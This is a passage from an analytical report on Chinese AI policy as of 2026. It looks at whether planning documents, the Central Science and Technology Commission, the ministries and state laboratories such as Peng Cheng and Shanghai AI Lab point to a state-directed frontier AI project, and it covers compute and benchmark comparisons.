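The opinions also say that China should have a secure and reliable supply of core AI technologies by 2027. This is the closest that either AI Plus or the manufacturing opinions come to a dated goal for the technology itself, but it includes no measure of capability. "Secure and reliable" most naturally means that foreign governments cannot cut off the supply, so China could meet the goal with chips and models well behind the American ones.

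The signatories include the industry ministry, the planning commission, the internet regulator, the education and commerce ministries, the body that supervises central state-owned enterprises, the market regulator and the data administration. The finance ministry, which controls the budget, and the science ministry, which runs research programmes, did not sign. A document that set up a national research project would probably need both signatures.

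Later documents in 2026 expanded AI Plus. In June the State Council issued an education plan that extends AI teaching to every stage of schooling, according to 每日经济新闻's *国务院：推进人工智能全学段教育 提升学生人工智能素养* (2026). In July the planning commission and other departments published a plan for international cooperation that covers eight areas, from data and computing power to ethics, according to Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026).

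The industry ministry followed in September with a plan for the software industry. It aims to have more than 20,000 major software companies using advanced coding tools by 2028 and to create 100 benchmark applications for software agents, according to *China looks to AI to sharpen software sector's competitive edge* (闫, 2026). Companies near the frontier will presumably supply the strong models that good coding tools need, but the ministry will count the companies that use the tools.

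Officials also count AI suppliers. According to the ministry's latest figures, reported in 一财网's *深化拓展“人工智能+”，国常会最新部署* (2026), China has more than 6,600 AI companies and a core AI industry worth over 1.2 trillion yuan. A government that wanted to gather talent into one project would have less reason to publicize how many companies employ it.

### Extraordinary measures, and for what

The Five-Year Plan calls for "unconventional measures" (超常规措施, also translated as "extraordinary measures") in the first section of Chapter 8, on winning the battle for core technologies. The measures are meant to achieve "decisive breakthroughs" in integrated circuits, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing.

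AI appears in the next section, on strategic frontier fields, together with quantum technology, biotechnology and new energy. The instruction there is to carry out "strategic deployments", speed up breakthroughs in basic theory and underlying technology, and apply the results. A press report that China has ordered extraordinary measures for AI therefore merges two neighbouring sections.

Such a report would be partly defensible, because the list covers much of what AI depends on. AI chips are integrated circuits, and the programs that connect a chip to a model are basic software. The plan's summary of its AI research goals puts these two items first, before model architectures. An official could also argue that AI itself belongs on the list, because the Chinese text ends with 等, roughly "and other". That argument is weak, because the plan gives AI a different place a few lines later, so leaving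 it off the list was clearly not an oversight.

So Beijing has declared an emergency over the inputs to AI but not over the models. This makes sense if leaders worry most about what foreign governments can withhold. More and better domestic chips would help every Chinese developer, and would also give the central government a supply to allocate if it later chose to do so.

The same section describes some of the methods. One is a special mechanism for assigning people to major tasks (重大任务人才特殊调配机制), which a frontier project would need to move researchers away from their employers. Others use competition, so even at its most urgent the plan does not assume that one team should do all the work. Under 揭榜挂帅 ("unveil the list and take command"), the government posts a problem and teams bid to solve it. Under 赛马 ("horse racing"), several teams pursue the same goal and the authorities compare their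 progress. The plan also suggests prizes and payment after delivery.

Chapter 11 of the Five-Year Plan directs universities to set up urgently needed degree subjects in AI and integrated circuits in an "extraordinary" (超常规) way, the plan's only use of the word for AI. EUCLERA translates this as "unprecedentedly planned", so someone searching the English text for "unconventional" would miss it. AI Plus similarly calls for "unconventional approaches" to training leading AI talent. These clauses may help a university open a department faster than usual, but they would do little for a model due in 2027 or 2028 because the students will take years to graduate.

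### A new way to organise algorithm research

A clause in Chapter 12 comes closest, among the plan's clauses on AI, to an order about how to organise model development. It calls for building a "task-oriented, flexibly authorized, and cross-domain collaborative" way of organising algorithm innovation (任务导向、灵活授权、跨域协同的算法创新组织模式). AI Plus has no such clause, but it does call for research into more efficient training and running of models, which the plan repeats right after the Chapter 12 wording.

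The clause could equally describe the beginnings of a central project or a reform of research grants. The wording fits a central project because "task-oriented" implies that somebody sets the tasks, "cross-domain" suggests drawing people from several institutions, and 构建 ("build") is a strong verb. It also fits a grant reform. Under Chapter 9, scientists on state-funded projects are to get more power to choose their technical route, spend their budgets and direct resources, which is close to what "flexibly authorized" would mean in practice.

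The grant reform seems more likely. The clause names no institution, date or sum, and the one next to it concerns efficiency, a natural interest for a country short of chips. A section that encourages agents, robots and several other lines of research at once would also be an odd place to announce a national project. But the clause is general enough for a ministry to cite later as its authority for something much larger. The first document that names an organisation under this "model" will show how officials interpret the clause, and possibly what the drafters meant.

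A project could also grow out of a company's existing work. Chapter 10 provides for bringing qualified companies' major research projects into the national science programme, and Chapter 18 supports capable private companies in leading national technology tasks. Under these clauses, the state could adopt DeepSeek's or Alibaba's next model as a national task without founding a new body. At first the change might be only a new entry in a list of funded projects, and it would look like an ordinary subsidy until rivals had to give up staff or chips.

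### How officials are to carry out the plan

Chapter 62 divides the plan's tasks by how officials should pursue them. Officials are to divide up and assign responsibility for binding targets and for tasks in public services, the environment and security. For industrial development, they are to create a favourable policy and legal environment. Most of the plan's AI work falls under industrial development, so the default is for officials to support companies rather than give them orders.

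Major engineering projects identified in the plan receive faster approval and priority for funding and sites, and the central government guarantees land for the most important ones. Projects still in preparation may begin construction "when conditions are ripe". The very large computing cluster that the plan directs officials to study probably belongs to this group. If so, the government could decide to build it by approving the project, without issuing a new directive.

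Changing the plan itself is harder, because the State Council has to propose an amendment, the Party's Central Committee has to approve it, and the legislature's Standing Committee then examines it. A government that wanted to start a project quietly would avoid this route. It could more easily use one of the specialised national plans that officials must draw up under Chapter 62 alongside the main one.

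### The new whole-of-nation system

"New whole-of-nation system" (新型举国体制) is the set phrase that sounds most like a central AI project. It means concentrating the resources of the state, companies and research institutes on a chosen technology while still using markets. At the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI, Xi Jinping called in a single sentence for making full use of the system's strengths, for self-reliance and for an emphasis on applications.

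That is the most direct link between the phrase and AI, since it came from the top leader at a meeting about AI. But AI Plus does not contain the phrase, although lower bodies normally repeat the set phrases that leaders want them to act on. The simplest explanation is that spreading AI through the economy requires thousands of companies to act on their own, and concentrating resources would not help much. Xi's instruction may also have gone out in an unpublished document, for a purpose other than AI Plus.

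The Five-Year Plan uses the phrase "whole-of-nation" again at the start of Chapter 8, where it calls for "improving" the system. This opening applies to the whole chapter, including both the extraordinary measures for chips and the frontier fields, which range from AI, quantum computers and nuclear fusion to children's medicines, deep-sea mining and a reusable heavy rocket. If all of these are whole-of-nation efforts, the phrase doesn't show whether the state is concentrating its resources on a field or only paying for research in it.

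Wide use has therefore weakened the phrase as an indicator. It still expresses a belief that the state should organise important research, and it gives officials political cover for pooling resources, but its appearance in another speech on AI would add very little. A sentence applying the system to a specific model under a named leader would be significant, mostly because of those two details.

Xi's best-known appearance on AI in 2026 was a speech to foreign guests in Shanghai on 17 July (习, 2026, *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话（全文）*). In the speech's title, he invites other countries to build a fair system of global AI governance together. Leaders seldom use such speeches to tell their own ministries what to do, so this one is a poor guide to domestic plans, whatever phrases it contains.

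### Central texts of autumn 2026

Beijing had several chances to announce a change of course in October 2026. On 9 October, the Central Committee and the State Council jointly issued opinions on developing "new quality productive forces", the Party's term for growth based on advanced technology. A joint directive like this could have ordered provinces to give up engineers and chips.

*再提“人工智能+”！国务院最新部署* (张, 2026) reports that the leaders again called for full implementation of AI Plus. They want faster adoption of smart cars, AI phones and computers, and humanoid robots, as well as sites for testing AI products in different industries. They also want breakthroughs in basic theory and core technology and a better supply of computing power, algorithms and data. These requests closely follow the Five-Year Plan, and the passage on AI assigns none of them to a particular laboratory or company.

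A week later Premier Li Qiang chaired a State Council meeting that heard a progress report on AI Plus. 新华社's readout, *国常会：注重以落地应用牵引技术创新，不断深化拓展“人工智能+”行动*, describes AI as a "key variable" for future development and puts practical applications first, saying they should pull technological innovation along (以落地应用牵引技术创新). It also calls for work on core technologies and algorithms, better coordination of computing with electricity supply, and more high-quality data. It does not mention the whole-of-nation system.

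The government's theory is roughly one of 牵引, or "pull", in which factories and hospitals find out what they need and developers improve their models to supply it. Pan Helin, an economist on an expert committee of the industry ministry, put the point more bluntly to 张, arguing that China should put its limited resources where they produce value quickly rather than throw itself into pure theory or a contest over model size. That is one adviser's opinion, but it fits the readout well. Justifying a frontier project would require the opposite argument, that a sufficiently capable model is worth building before anyone knows who will use it.

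On 21 October the general offices of the Central Committee and the State Council issued opinions on scientific and industrial innovation. The columnist 谢 (2026), in *答好“人工智能+”这道“应用题”*, presents the month's documents as a closely spaced series of policies. The official line had not visibly changed by 3 December, when the 中新网 headline *全面实施“人工智能+”行动 数智浪潮重塑千行百业* (2026) used the Plan's wording, "fully implement AI Plus".

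The October texts are good evidence that the public policy had not changed, but weaker evidence about a secret one. The readout of Li's meeting ends with the standard line that participants "also studied other matters", which could include a classified project. Such a project could coexist with AI Plus, because telling hospitals to use AI does not prevent a laboratory from training a new model.

### Changes in wording that would mark a shift

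The table sets present wording beside invented wording that would point towards a state-directed frontier project.

| Subject | Wording now | Wording that would mark a shift |
|---|---|---|
| Extraordinary measures | Chips, machine tools, instruments, basic software, materials and biomanufacturing | The same list with "general large models" added |
| Responsibility | The planning commission "shall strengthen overall coordination" | One named laboratory, company or office leads, and the others must release staff and chips to it |
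| Capability | More than 90 percent adoption by 2030; secure supply of core technology by 2027 | A model that reaches a stated level of ability by a stated year |
| Technical route | "Multi-path technology exploration" | A single route that all participants must follow |
| Algorithm research | A "task-oriented" way of organising it, with no organisation named | A named body that sets the tasks and judges the results |
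| Applications | Applications pull innovation along | Build the most capable model first, and let applications follow |

The change in responsibility would be the most informative sign, because ministries can call anything urgent without giving up power. An order that lets one body take another's engineers hurts the body that loses them, so leaders would need a strong reason to issue it. The choice of lead would also be informative, since a company would suggest that the state was taking over an existing effort and a new office would suggest that it intended to combine several.

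A dated capability goal would be nearly as strong a sign if it described what the model could do. "World-leading by 2028" would not be enough, since officials can nearly always find a ranking that something Chinese leads. A goal such as carrying out AI research without human help would be much harder to explain as industrial promotion, though it would not show whether one team or several were to pursue it.

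Adding models to the list for extraordinary measures would show that leaders had come to see Chinese models, as well as Chinese chips, as a dangerous weakness. But this change would be easier to overrate, because six fields are already on the list and the plan's methods for them include bidding and competition between teams. The most likely first result would be more money for several developers.

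A lower priority for applications would be the hardest change to detect, because the adoption targets run to 2030 and no ministry gains by withdrawing them. It would more likely show in what leaders ask about. The premier's progress meeting in October 2026 concerned AI Plus and its uses in the economy. If leaders at a later meeting of the same kind heard a report on a single training run, the priority would have changed even if all the old targets remained in force.

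## The Central Science and Technology Commission and the ministries

An order to build one national model would need an organisation able to carry it out. In March 2023 the Party created the Central Science and Technology Commission (中央科技委员会), which might be able to do so, and partly dismantled the Ministry of Science and Technology. If the commission can already run a single AI project, China could start one without further reorganisation, and outsiders watching for a new AI ministry would miss it.

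### What the 2023 reform did

CSET's translation of the *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions* (2023) sets out the commission's powers. The commission reviews national science strategies and plans, decides how to arrange the national laboratories (research bodies to which the central government assigns state missions), and coordinates civilian and military technology. It can also "determine national strategic S&T tasks and major scientific research projects", which would cover a decision to build one national frontier model.

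The commission replaced four leading groups, which are committees of senior officials that coordinate several ministries on one subject, but it did not get its own staff. Under the Chinese text of the plan, the restructured science ministry takes on the duties of the commission's office "as a whole" (整体承担), so the officials who serve the commission also have a ministry to run. The drafters chose not to give the science commission a separate office, although the same plan set up a Central Financial Commission with one, listed among the Central Committee's own bodies.

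The reform shrank the Ministry of Science and Technology. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology took over planning for high technology and its industrial use, along with oversight of science parks and technology markets. Chemistry World described the industry ministry as the apparent winner of the reform. The agriculture ministry took over rural science, and the human resources ministry took over the recruitment of foreign experts. Research policy for social development went to several bodies, including the planning commission and the health commission.

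The science ministry kept responsibility for basic research, the construction of national laboratories and the national major projects, often called megaprojects, which concentrate state research money on chosen technologies. But it no longer runs research directly. Xiao Jie, then secretary-general of the State Council, told the legislature on 7 March 2023 that the ministry would stop reviewing and managing individual projects. Instead, it would supervise the agencies that did this work and check their results. The ministry could therefore propose and audit a frontier project, but another organization would have to run it.

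Xiao justified the reform by pointing to international competition and foreign efforts to contain China, which he said required better coordination of scientific work on core technologies. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University said in Caixin Global's *Why China Is Restructuring Its Science and Tech Ministry* (2023) that national research tasks were scattered among many ministries, each with its own plans and projects.

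Neither explanation is specific to frontier AI. *Reorganization of China's Science and Technology System* (Naughton, Cheung and colleagues, 2023) reports that the changes had been in preparation for several years, so officials must have started on them well before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

The legislature considered only the changes to state bodies. The Party's Central Committee approved the commission, and the Party could create a commission for AI in the same way, without a legislative vote.

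### A commission that publishes almost nothing

For its first fifteen months, outsiders did not know who led the commission. Asia Society's *Beijing's Tech Restructuring Signals Enhanced Competition With the United States* presumed it would be Xi Jinping. In June 2024, Xinhua's *Senior Chinese official urges promotion of sci-tech advancement* identified the director as Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier whose seat on the Politburo Standing Committee places him above every minister and provincial Party secretary.

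In *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology*, Zheng took Ding's appointment as a sign that Xi was delegating more power. In *Reading the Tea Leaves on China's New Central Science and Technology Commission*, Goodrich (2024) thinks Xi wanted somebody who knew the subject, since Ding studied engineering and spent nearly two decades in materials research and science administration.

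Ding still held the post in January 2026, according to Xinhua's *Senior Chinese official urges steady, sustained sci-tech progress* (2026). In July, a photo caption in Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses implementation of sci-tech policies for greater self-reliance* (2026) identified him only as a vice premier and Standing Committee member, although the caption from a similar meeting in 2024 had also mentioned the commission. A single caption is weak evidence that he has left the post. The next national science conference may show whether he still holds it; the conference has been held in January for the past two years.

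Information about the commission's meetings is also indirect. According to Wikiwand's *Central Science and Technology Commission*, the commission first met in July 2023, and the science ministry then announced on its website that officials were studying the outcome. Goodrich found a Beijing city report that mentioned at least three meetings by January 2024, and estimates that the commission meets about once a quarter. The commission's full membership is secret, though the Ministry of Natural Resources has disclosed its seat.

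Goodrich also inferred some of the commission's decisions from announcements by the beneficiaries. The commission's office approved a laboratory in Xinjiang for extracting very deep oil. The commission itself approved innovation zones in Beijing and Shanghai, rules for central funding of local science, and a megaproject on deep-earth exploration and mining. The megaproject was not on China's original list, so the commission can evidently add a large national project without waiting for a new long-term plan.

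Goodrich found almost no public reference to the commission in connection with AI or semiconductors, though he is nearly certain that it deals with both in private. China certainly has a centrally coordinated chip drive, so if the commission can keep its part in that out of public view, the lack of public references to AI is very weak evidence that it isn't involved in AI. Evidence is more likely to come from possible recipients, because an institute or city that won a share of an AI project would have the same reasons to boast as the Xinjiang laboratory had, unless officials told it not to.

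### Who controls what

Below the commission, authority over AI is divided among bodies that each control something a frontier project would need.

| Body | Main lever over AI | What it would lack for a frontier project |
|---|---|---|
| National Development and Reform Commission | Coordinates AI Plus, plans large investments | Control of companies' researchers and chips |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Promotes the AI industry, sets standards | Control of basic research and national laboratories |
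| Ministry of Science and Technology | Basic research, national laboratories, megaprojects | Compute, and a role in managing individual projects |
| Cyberspace Administration | Licenses generative AI services | Money, chips and researchers |
| National Data Administration | Data policy, layout of digital infrastructure | Independent rank, since the planning commission manages it |
| State-assets regulator (SASAC) | Supervises centrally owned companies | Any hold over private developers |
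| Provinces | Local funds and subsidies, land | Authority outside their own territory |

The National Data Administration, the other important product of the 2023 reform, took over plans for a "digital China" from the office of the Party's cyberspace commission and digital infrastructure from the planning commission. This brought data and computing infrastructure closer together but left models with other bodies. The cyberspace office, which is also the Cyberspace Administration, kept its control over what reaches the public. It can block a model's release but has no means of getting one built. MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a timeline from a German research institute on China, traces the licensing of generative AI back to a filing portal for recommendation algorithms that opened in 2022.

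Most of these bodies use their own policy tools for their own purposes. The science minister, Yin Hejun, promised work on new model algorithms and high-end computing chips, according to *China to strengthen the development of AI technologies* (Li, 2025). The industry ministry has concentrated on standards that let products work together. By August 2026, China had almost 200 AI standards (*China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector*, 2026).

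The state-assets regulator has come closest to assembling resources. In February 2026, its chairman told centrally owned companies to become key providers of AI computing infrastructure (Ren, 2026, *AI sector urged to better serve overall development*). Under the regulator's guidance, those companies also formed a consortium with private firms and universities for embodied AI, meaning AI that controls robots and other machines (Xinhua, 2026, *China's central SOEs launch embodied intelligence consortium*). The consortium shows that the state can get public and private developers to join one organisation. But consortium members normally keep their own staff and chips, and nothing in the announcement suggests that these members gave theirs up.

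The provinces pursue different plans. According to a survey of their 2026 work reports, published on the news site Huanqiu, Beijing wants large clusters of domestic chips, Hebei wants to make two of its cities national centres for computing, and Zhejiang wants the best conditions for open-source AI. The 2023 reform left each provincial Party committee to set up its own science commission according to local conditions. Goodrich found that these commissions mostly discuss bottleneck technologies and Party leadership, which suggests that the central commission does too.

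### Counting signatures

The number of bodies that have to issue a document together is a rough measure of divided authority. Eight bodies issued the manufacturing opinions of January 2026. Four bodies, the NDRC, the energy administration, the industry ministry and the data administration, issued the *Action Plan for Promoting Two-Way Empowerment Between Artificial Intelligence and Energy* (2026). Only the industry ministry and the data administration issued a programme to match AI models with industrial data in 20 sectors, according to a Xinhua report of April 2026.

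The number of issuers varies because tasks involve different sets of local offices. The energy plan went to provincial development commissions, energy bureaus, industry departments and data departments, one set of offices for each issuer. A ministry needs a co-signatory for every set of offices outside its own, so the count measures how many chains of command a task crosses. It does not measure how much the issuers disagree. Manufacturing will always involve more issuers than data does.

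A document can also have few signatories for opposite reasons. The State Council issued AI Plus alone because it outranks every body that had to comply, while a ministry may sign alone because its document requires nothing of other bodies. The number of signatories is therefore informative only alongside what the document requires. An order to move chips out of a state telecom company, researchers out of universities and electricity to a new site would at present need signatures from at least the state-assets regulator, the education ministry and the energy administration. If one office below the State Council issued such an order alone and the others complied, authority over AI would have shifted to that office.

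The industry ministry and the data administration issued all three of these documents, and the science ministry issued none. This fits the division of labour from 2023, when the science ministry gave up industrial technology. It also means that the science ministry, which serves the central commission, has had little visible part in AI Plus. If it began to co-sign documents on computing power or large models, that would be worth following up, because it might mean that the commission had become involved.

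### Command post or supervisory board

One plausible interpretation of the reform is that the Party created a central body that could run a single national project. The commission's powers and Ding's rank support this. The Asia Society expected the science ministry to come out "leaner but more powerful", and the Jamestown Foundation describes an increasingly centralised technology planning system in which state institutions, elite laboratories and companies mobilise together.

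In the other interpretation, the Party centralised oversight and spread the work among the ministries. Naughton and colleagues consider most of the measures reasonable attempts to limit the drawbacks of running science as a campaign. They expect conflicts between ministries to continue in new places. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, calls the result "managed pluralism", in which the state supplies energy, computing and talent, and companies compete within the system it has built. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* similarly argues that the central government has not yet settled on one approach to AI and is supporting several.

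Secrecy, a senior director and frequent talk of unified leadership are consistent with the commission being either a command post or a supervisory board. If the commission wanted something that another organization controlled, a command post would take it, appoint a person to use it and replace that person if the work fell behind, while a supervisory board would approve proposals, read reports and leave the ministries to negotiate.

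From what is known, the commission seems to act like a supervisory board. It approved a laboratory, a megaproject and regional plans that other bodies would carry out. It receives reports from ministries twice a year, and its office reviews a major research programme together with the finance ministry. Goodrich found no case in which it moved people or equipment from one organisation to another. However, his evidence mostly concerns oil, mining and regional policy and ends in September 2024, so the commission might treat AI differently.

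The Jamestown Foundation's own examples also suggest that the work is dispersed. They include a competition in Inner Mongolia with more than 120 companies, another in Anhui with more than 300 teams, a Shanghai city programme and a meeting at the industry ministry. These examples show widespread official interest in general AI, but none involves the central commission, and they are what one would expect if many governments and ministries were each starting their own projects.

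The second interpretation is therefore better for now. But the commission still has the formal power to choose a national AI project, and it could assign the work to an existing laboratory or company. The lack of a new AI ministry is therefore only weak evidence against a project, and the first visible change might be at the organisation that received the task.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

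No central reorganisation of AI work had become public by early December 2026. Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for comprehensive push in AI innovation, application* (2026) reports that the premier led a State Council study session on AI in February, but a study session does not transfer powers. In March, the industry ministry set up a committee to standardise humanoid robots.

The planning commission and the industry ministry were still running separate programmes in November 2026, according to Xinhua's review of that month's AI news. The planning commission intended to organise research on AI for mining, work at height and disaster rescue. The industry ministry and five other departments chose 34 factories as models of automation.

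Xinhua (2025) reported that several local governments had gone further and set up AI development bureaus, including one that opened in Guangzhou's Haizhu District on 28 December 2025. The district hoped that dedicated staff would deal with "fragmented management" and scattered resources, the same complaint Xue Lan had made about national research. A district bureau exists to attract and help local companies, so more such bureaus would mean more competition to attract AI developers. A national bureau with the same name might at first only attract and help companies too.

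In September, Minister of State Security Chen Yixin called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). If Beijing creates a central AI body in the next year or two, its purpose may well be to prevent and control such risks.

The Party carried out large reorganisations in 2018 and 2023, each a few months after a Party congress. The next congress is due in 2027, so the next round would normally come in spring 2028. Officials who only wanted to tidy up responsibilities would probably wait until then, so a new AI body in early 2027 would suggest that leaders thought the matter urgent.

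### Institutional changes that would mark a shift

A leading group or special commission for AI would be the easiest change to make. Its purpose would matter more than its existence, because leaders could create one to promote AI Plus or to control risks. The location of its office would be a good clue to its purpose. An office in the planning commission would suggest AI Plus, and one in the Cyberspace Administration would suggest regulation. A group that answered directly to the Politburo Standing Committee and had a research goal would look more like the Central Special Committee that oversaw China's nuclear weapons and satellite programme. Xi chairing it himself would add to the evidence, though he has chaired many bodies that ran no project.

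A full-time project office for AI would be much stronger evidence of mobilization. The Central Financial Commission is a precedent for a Party commission with its own staff. An AI office would need a director, permanent posts and money that the science ministry could not spend on other things. Outsiders might learn of the office before any announcement, from an official's biography, a job advertisement or an equipment purchase. The 2023 plan cut the staff of central bodies by 5 percent and reserved the recovered posts mainly for priority fields, so the office may not need to take posts from another ministry.

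Beijing could instead give one ministry control of both models and compute. The industry ministry is the most likely choice because it already promotes model companies and would mainly need to take over computing infrastructure from the planning commission and the data administration. That transfer alone might be only an administrative convenience. It would be stronger evidence of mobilization if the ministry could also allocate computing time, since planning where data centres go does not determine who trains models in them.

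Military membership is harder to assess. The central commission already coordinates military and civilian technology, but Goodrich could not establish what this involves in practice. An AI body with both officers and civilian scientists could be discussing how the armed forces use existing models. Such membership would point to a frontier project if the body also had a budget for training a model, or if its civilian members came from the leading developers.

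Of these changes, the secondment of company leaders would be the hardest to explain as anything other than mobilization. Executives often sit on government advisory panels, but that takes only a few days a year. If the heads of research at Alibaba, Zhipu and DeepSeek all left for the same state office, their companies would be giving up the people they most need to compete. Alibaba and Zhipu are listed companies, so they would have trouble hiding a senior executive's departure from investors. DeepSeek is not listed, so a departure there might be noticed only when a well-known name stopped appearing on its papers.

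## National laboratories and state-backed AI institutes

China could order an existing laboratory to build a national frontier model. Several state-backed institutes have AI researchers and a stated interest in AGI, and some have large computers. The institutes differ in rank, though the press often calls them all national laboratories. The strongest recent models from these institutes started from the work of a private company.

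### What the ranks mean

| Type | Who sets it up or designates it | Usual support | Role in the 15th Five-Year Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| National laboratory (国家实验室) | Central leadership | Central money for state missions | Lead major national tasks |
| National key laboratory (全国重点实验室) | Science ministry | Central grants, through a host university, institute or company | Support the national laboratories |
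| Provincial laboratory (省实验室) | Provincial government | Provincial and city money | None in the laboratory clauses |
| New-type research institution (新型研发机构) | Varies | A mix of city, ministry and company money | Officials should "encourage and regulate" them |

"New-type" describes how an institution works, not its rank, so a national laboratory can also be a new-type institution. The science ministry's 2019 guidance defines a new-type institution as an independent legal entity with several kinds of investor, market-style management and flexible hiring.

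National laboratories have the best claim to steady central funding because the central government assigns their missions. Other bodies rely more on competitive grants or on money from the city that founded them. A city that funded an institute to attract AI companies will be reluctant to divert it to a project elsewhere.

Traditional state institutes have a fixed number of permanent posts and follow public pay scales, so they struggle to compete with companies for engineers. New-type institutions can hire on contract, pay more and share staff with universities.

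Whether an institution's work is secret depends more on the task than on its rank, since even a company can do classified work with official approval. Outsiders already expect a national laboratory to keep some of its work secret, but an institute that recruits abroad and gives its models away would lose much of its appeal if it stopped publishing.

LabIndex's *PCL*, a page on an anonymous website, describes Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen as both a new-type institution and a cornerstone of the national laboratory system. The laboratory began as one of Guangdong's provincial laboratories, and Guangdong officials now count it as a national one. Its everyday name stayed the same, so tracking the name alone would have missed the promotion.

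Shanghai AI Laboratory calls itself a new-type research institution. Shanghai also has a national laboratory, Pujiang, which observers usually associate with AI. The relationship between the two is unclear. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence is a new-type research institution with city and ministry backing.

Zhongguancun Laboratory, also in Beijing, is a national laboratory. Its affiliated researchers publish mostly on computer networks and security, often with colleagues at Tsinghua University. That makes it a less obvious host for a large model, although its papers may cover only part of its work.

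### Peng Cheng Laboratory

Peng Cheng Laboratory opened in March 2018 to work on communication networks, cyberspace and AI. Its main asset is the Pengcheng Cloud Brain series of machines, which use Huawei's Ascend chips. LabIndex lists Cloud Brain II's capacity as 1,000 petaflops, or a million trillion operations per second. One Nvidia H100 performs about one petaflop in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, so the machine's listed capacity equals that of about 1,000 H100s.

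In 2021, companies came to Peng Cheng Laboratory to use its computing power, which was large for the time. Huawei and Peng Cheng researchers trained PanGu-α, a Chinese language model with 200 billion parameters, on 2,048 Ascend chips. Later that year, Baidu worked with the laboratory on ERNIE 3.0 Titan, which had 260 billion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3, the best-known model of the time, had 175 billion.

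A state laboratory has already hosted training runs of roughly frontier size, with two companies supplying much of the expertise. But these were partnerships, and both companies kept their own AI programmes. Huawei took part because it wanted to show that its chips could train large models.

The laboratory plans a larger successor, Cloud Brain III. Caixin's *State-Backed Lab Picks Huawei Chip to Power Mega AI Computer in China* (2023) reports that the laboratory's director, Gao Wen, announced it would use Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and reach up to 16,000 petaflops. That would take roughly 20,000 of the chips. It would probably still have less computing power than the 50,000 domestic chips behind Meituan's LongCat-2.0.

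According to LabIndex, the laboratory also began expanding Cloud Brain III towards this size in early 2026, to train models with more than ten trillion parameters, over three times the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3. If true, this would be the clearest sign of frontier ambitions at any state laboratory. But LabIndex is an anonymous website, which makes it weak evidence that the machine exists. A procurement notice or a supplier's accounts would be much stronger evidence.

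Shenzhen also has a shared Ascend 910C cluster. DIGITIMES reports that the first phase is fully allocated, that nearly 50 companies, universities and institutes have signed up for the second, and that the machines are in use 92 percent of the time. A central project that wanted these chips would have to displace current users, some of whom would probably complain. LabIndex also credits Peng Cheng with a leading role in a national network of computing centres, but because the network is spread over several cities, it is of little use for a single training run.

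### Shanghai AI Laboratory

Shanghai launched its AI laboratory in 2020. Tang Xiaoou, who founded the AI company SenseTime, directed it until his death in December 2023. Earlier that year, the laboratory and SenseTime trained InternLM, a 104-billion-parameter language model, from scratch.

Shanghai Open's *Towards AI4S 2.0* identifies Zhou Bowen as the laboratory's current director and chief scientist. He is also a professor at Tsinghua University, whose *Intern-S Series* (2025) lists him as head of the team that builds the laboratory's scientific models. Zhou thinks a feasible route to AGI is a "specializable generalist", a broadly capable model that can also become an expert in particular fields.

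The laboratory no longer trains its flagship models from scratch. *Intern-S1* (2025) reports that the team trained a 235-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen3 series on another 5 trillion tokens (fragments of text), about half of them scientific. Alibaba had already trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens.

In February 2026 the laboratory released Intern-S1-Pro, which has one trillion parameters. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026) repeats the laboratory's description of it as the largest open-source model of its kind. The laboratory's technical report, *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), shows that the team made it by expanding Intern-S1, so it also descends from Alibaba's model. Both Intern models consist of many "experts", sections that switch on only when needed. The team used Intern-S1's best-trained experts as starting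 points for a much larger set, then trained the result on 6 trillion more tokens.

The amount of computation was modest. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token. Intern-S1-Pro uses about 22 billion of its parameters at a time, so the calculation is

6 × 22 billion × 6 trillion ≈ 8 × 10²³ operations.

Cloud Brain II could complete this training run in a little over three weeks at 40 percent of its nominal capacity. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI used about 25 times as much computation for GPT-4, released in 2023. The figure for this run leaves out Alibaba's earlier training and the later rounds of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. The laboratory did not need many chips for this run, but we can't tell from the figure how many it has.

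The newest flagship, described in *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), came out in August with 397 billion parameters and was very probably built from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 model of the same size. Neither the paper nor the download page, InternLM's *Intern-S2-Preview-397B*, names a starting model. But a smaller version was "continued pretrained from Qwen3.5", according to InternLM's *Intern-S2-Preview*, and SemiAnalysis records that Alibaba released a Qwen3.5 model in February that also has 397 billion parameters.

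The laboratory compared Intern-S2 with company models in its own tests. Higher scores are better.

| Test | Intern-S2 | Qwen3.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 67.4 | 51.3 | 64.0 | 77.9 | 84.6 |
| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Pro) | 61.6 | 43.6 | 55.4 | 62.1 | 69.2 |
| Long practical tasks (WildClawBench) | 44.7 | 34.5 | 43.7 | 54.2 | 64.7 |
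| Automated research (ResearchClawBench) | 18.4 | 15.9 | 13.7 | 23.4 | 21.7 |
| Crystal structures (MP20) | 67.9 | 6.2 | 6.8 | 1.5 | 15.6 |

On general work, Intern-S2 is slightly ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro and behind GLM-5.2. In April, CAISI estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. Intern-S2 appeared four months later, so it was perhaps a year behind. This estimate is rough because CAISI used different tests. Chinese companies have also made progress since then. The laboratory did not include Kimi K3 in its comparison, and Zhipu has released GLM-5.4.

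The huge lead on crystal structures is less significant than it seems because the test comes with 27,136 training examples in the same format. A model trained on them has a big advantage over general models that were not. The lead still shows that the laboratory is trying to build a tool for scientists.

The gains over Qwen3.5 are more relevant to a frontier project, which would need the training skills behind them. If Intern-S2 started from that model, the laboratory's own training added 16 points on command-line work and 18 on software engineering. Its engineers also made reinforcement learning 1.7 times faster by having a small model draft text for the large one to check. However, the team generated some of its training examples with other developers' open models, so even this training depended partly on outside work.

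### The institutes in Beijing

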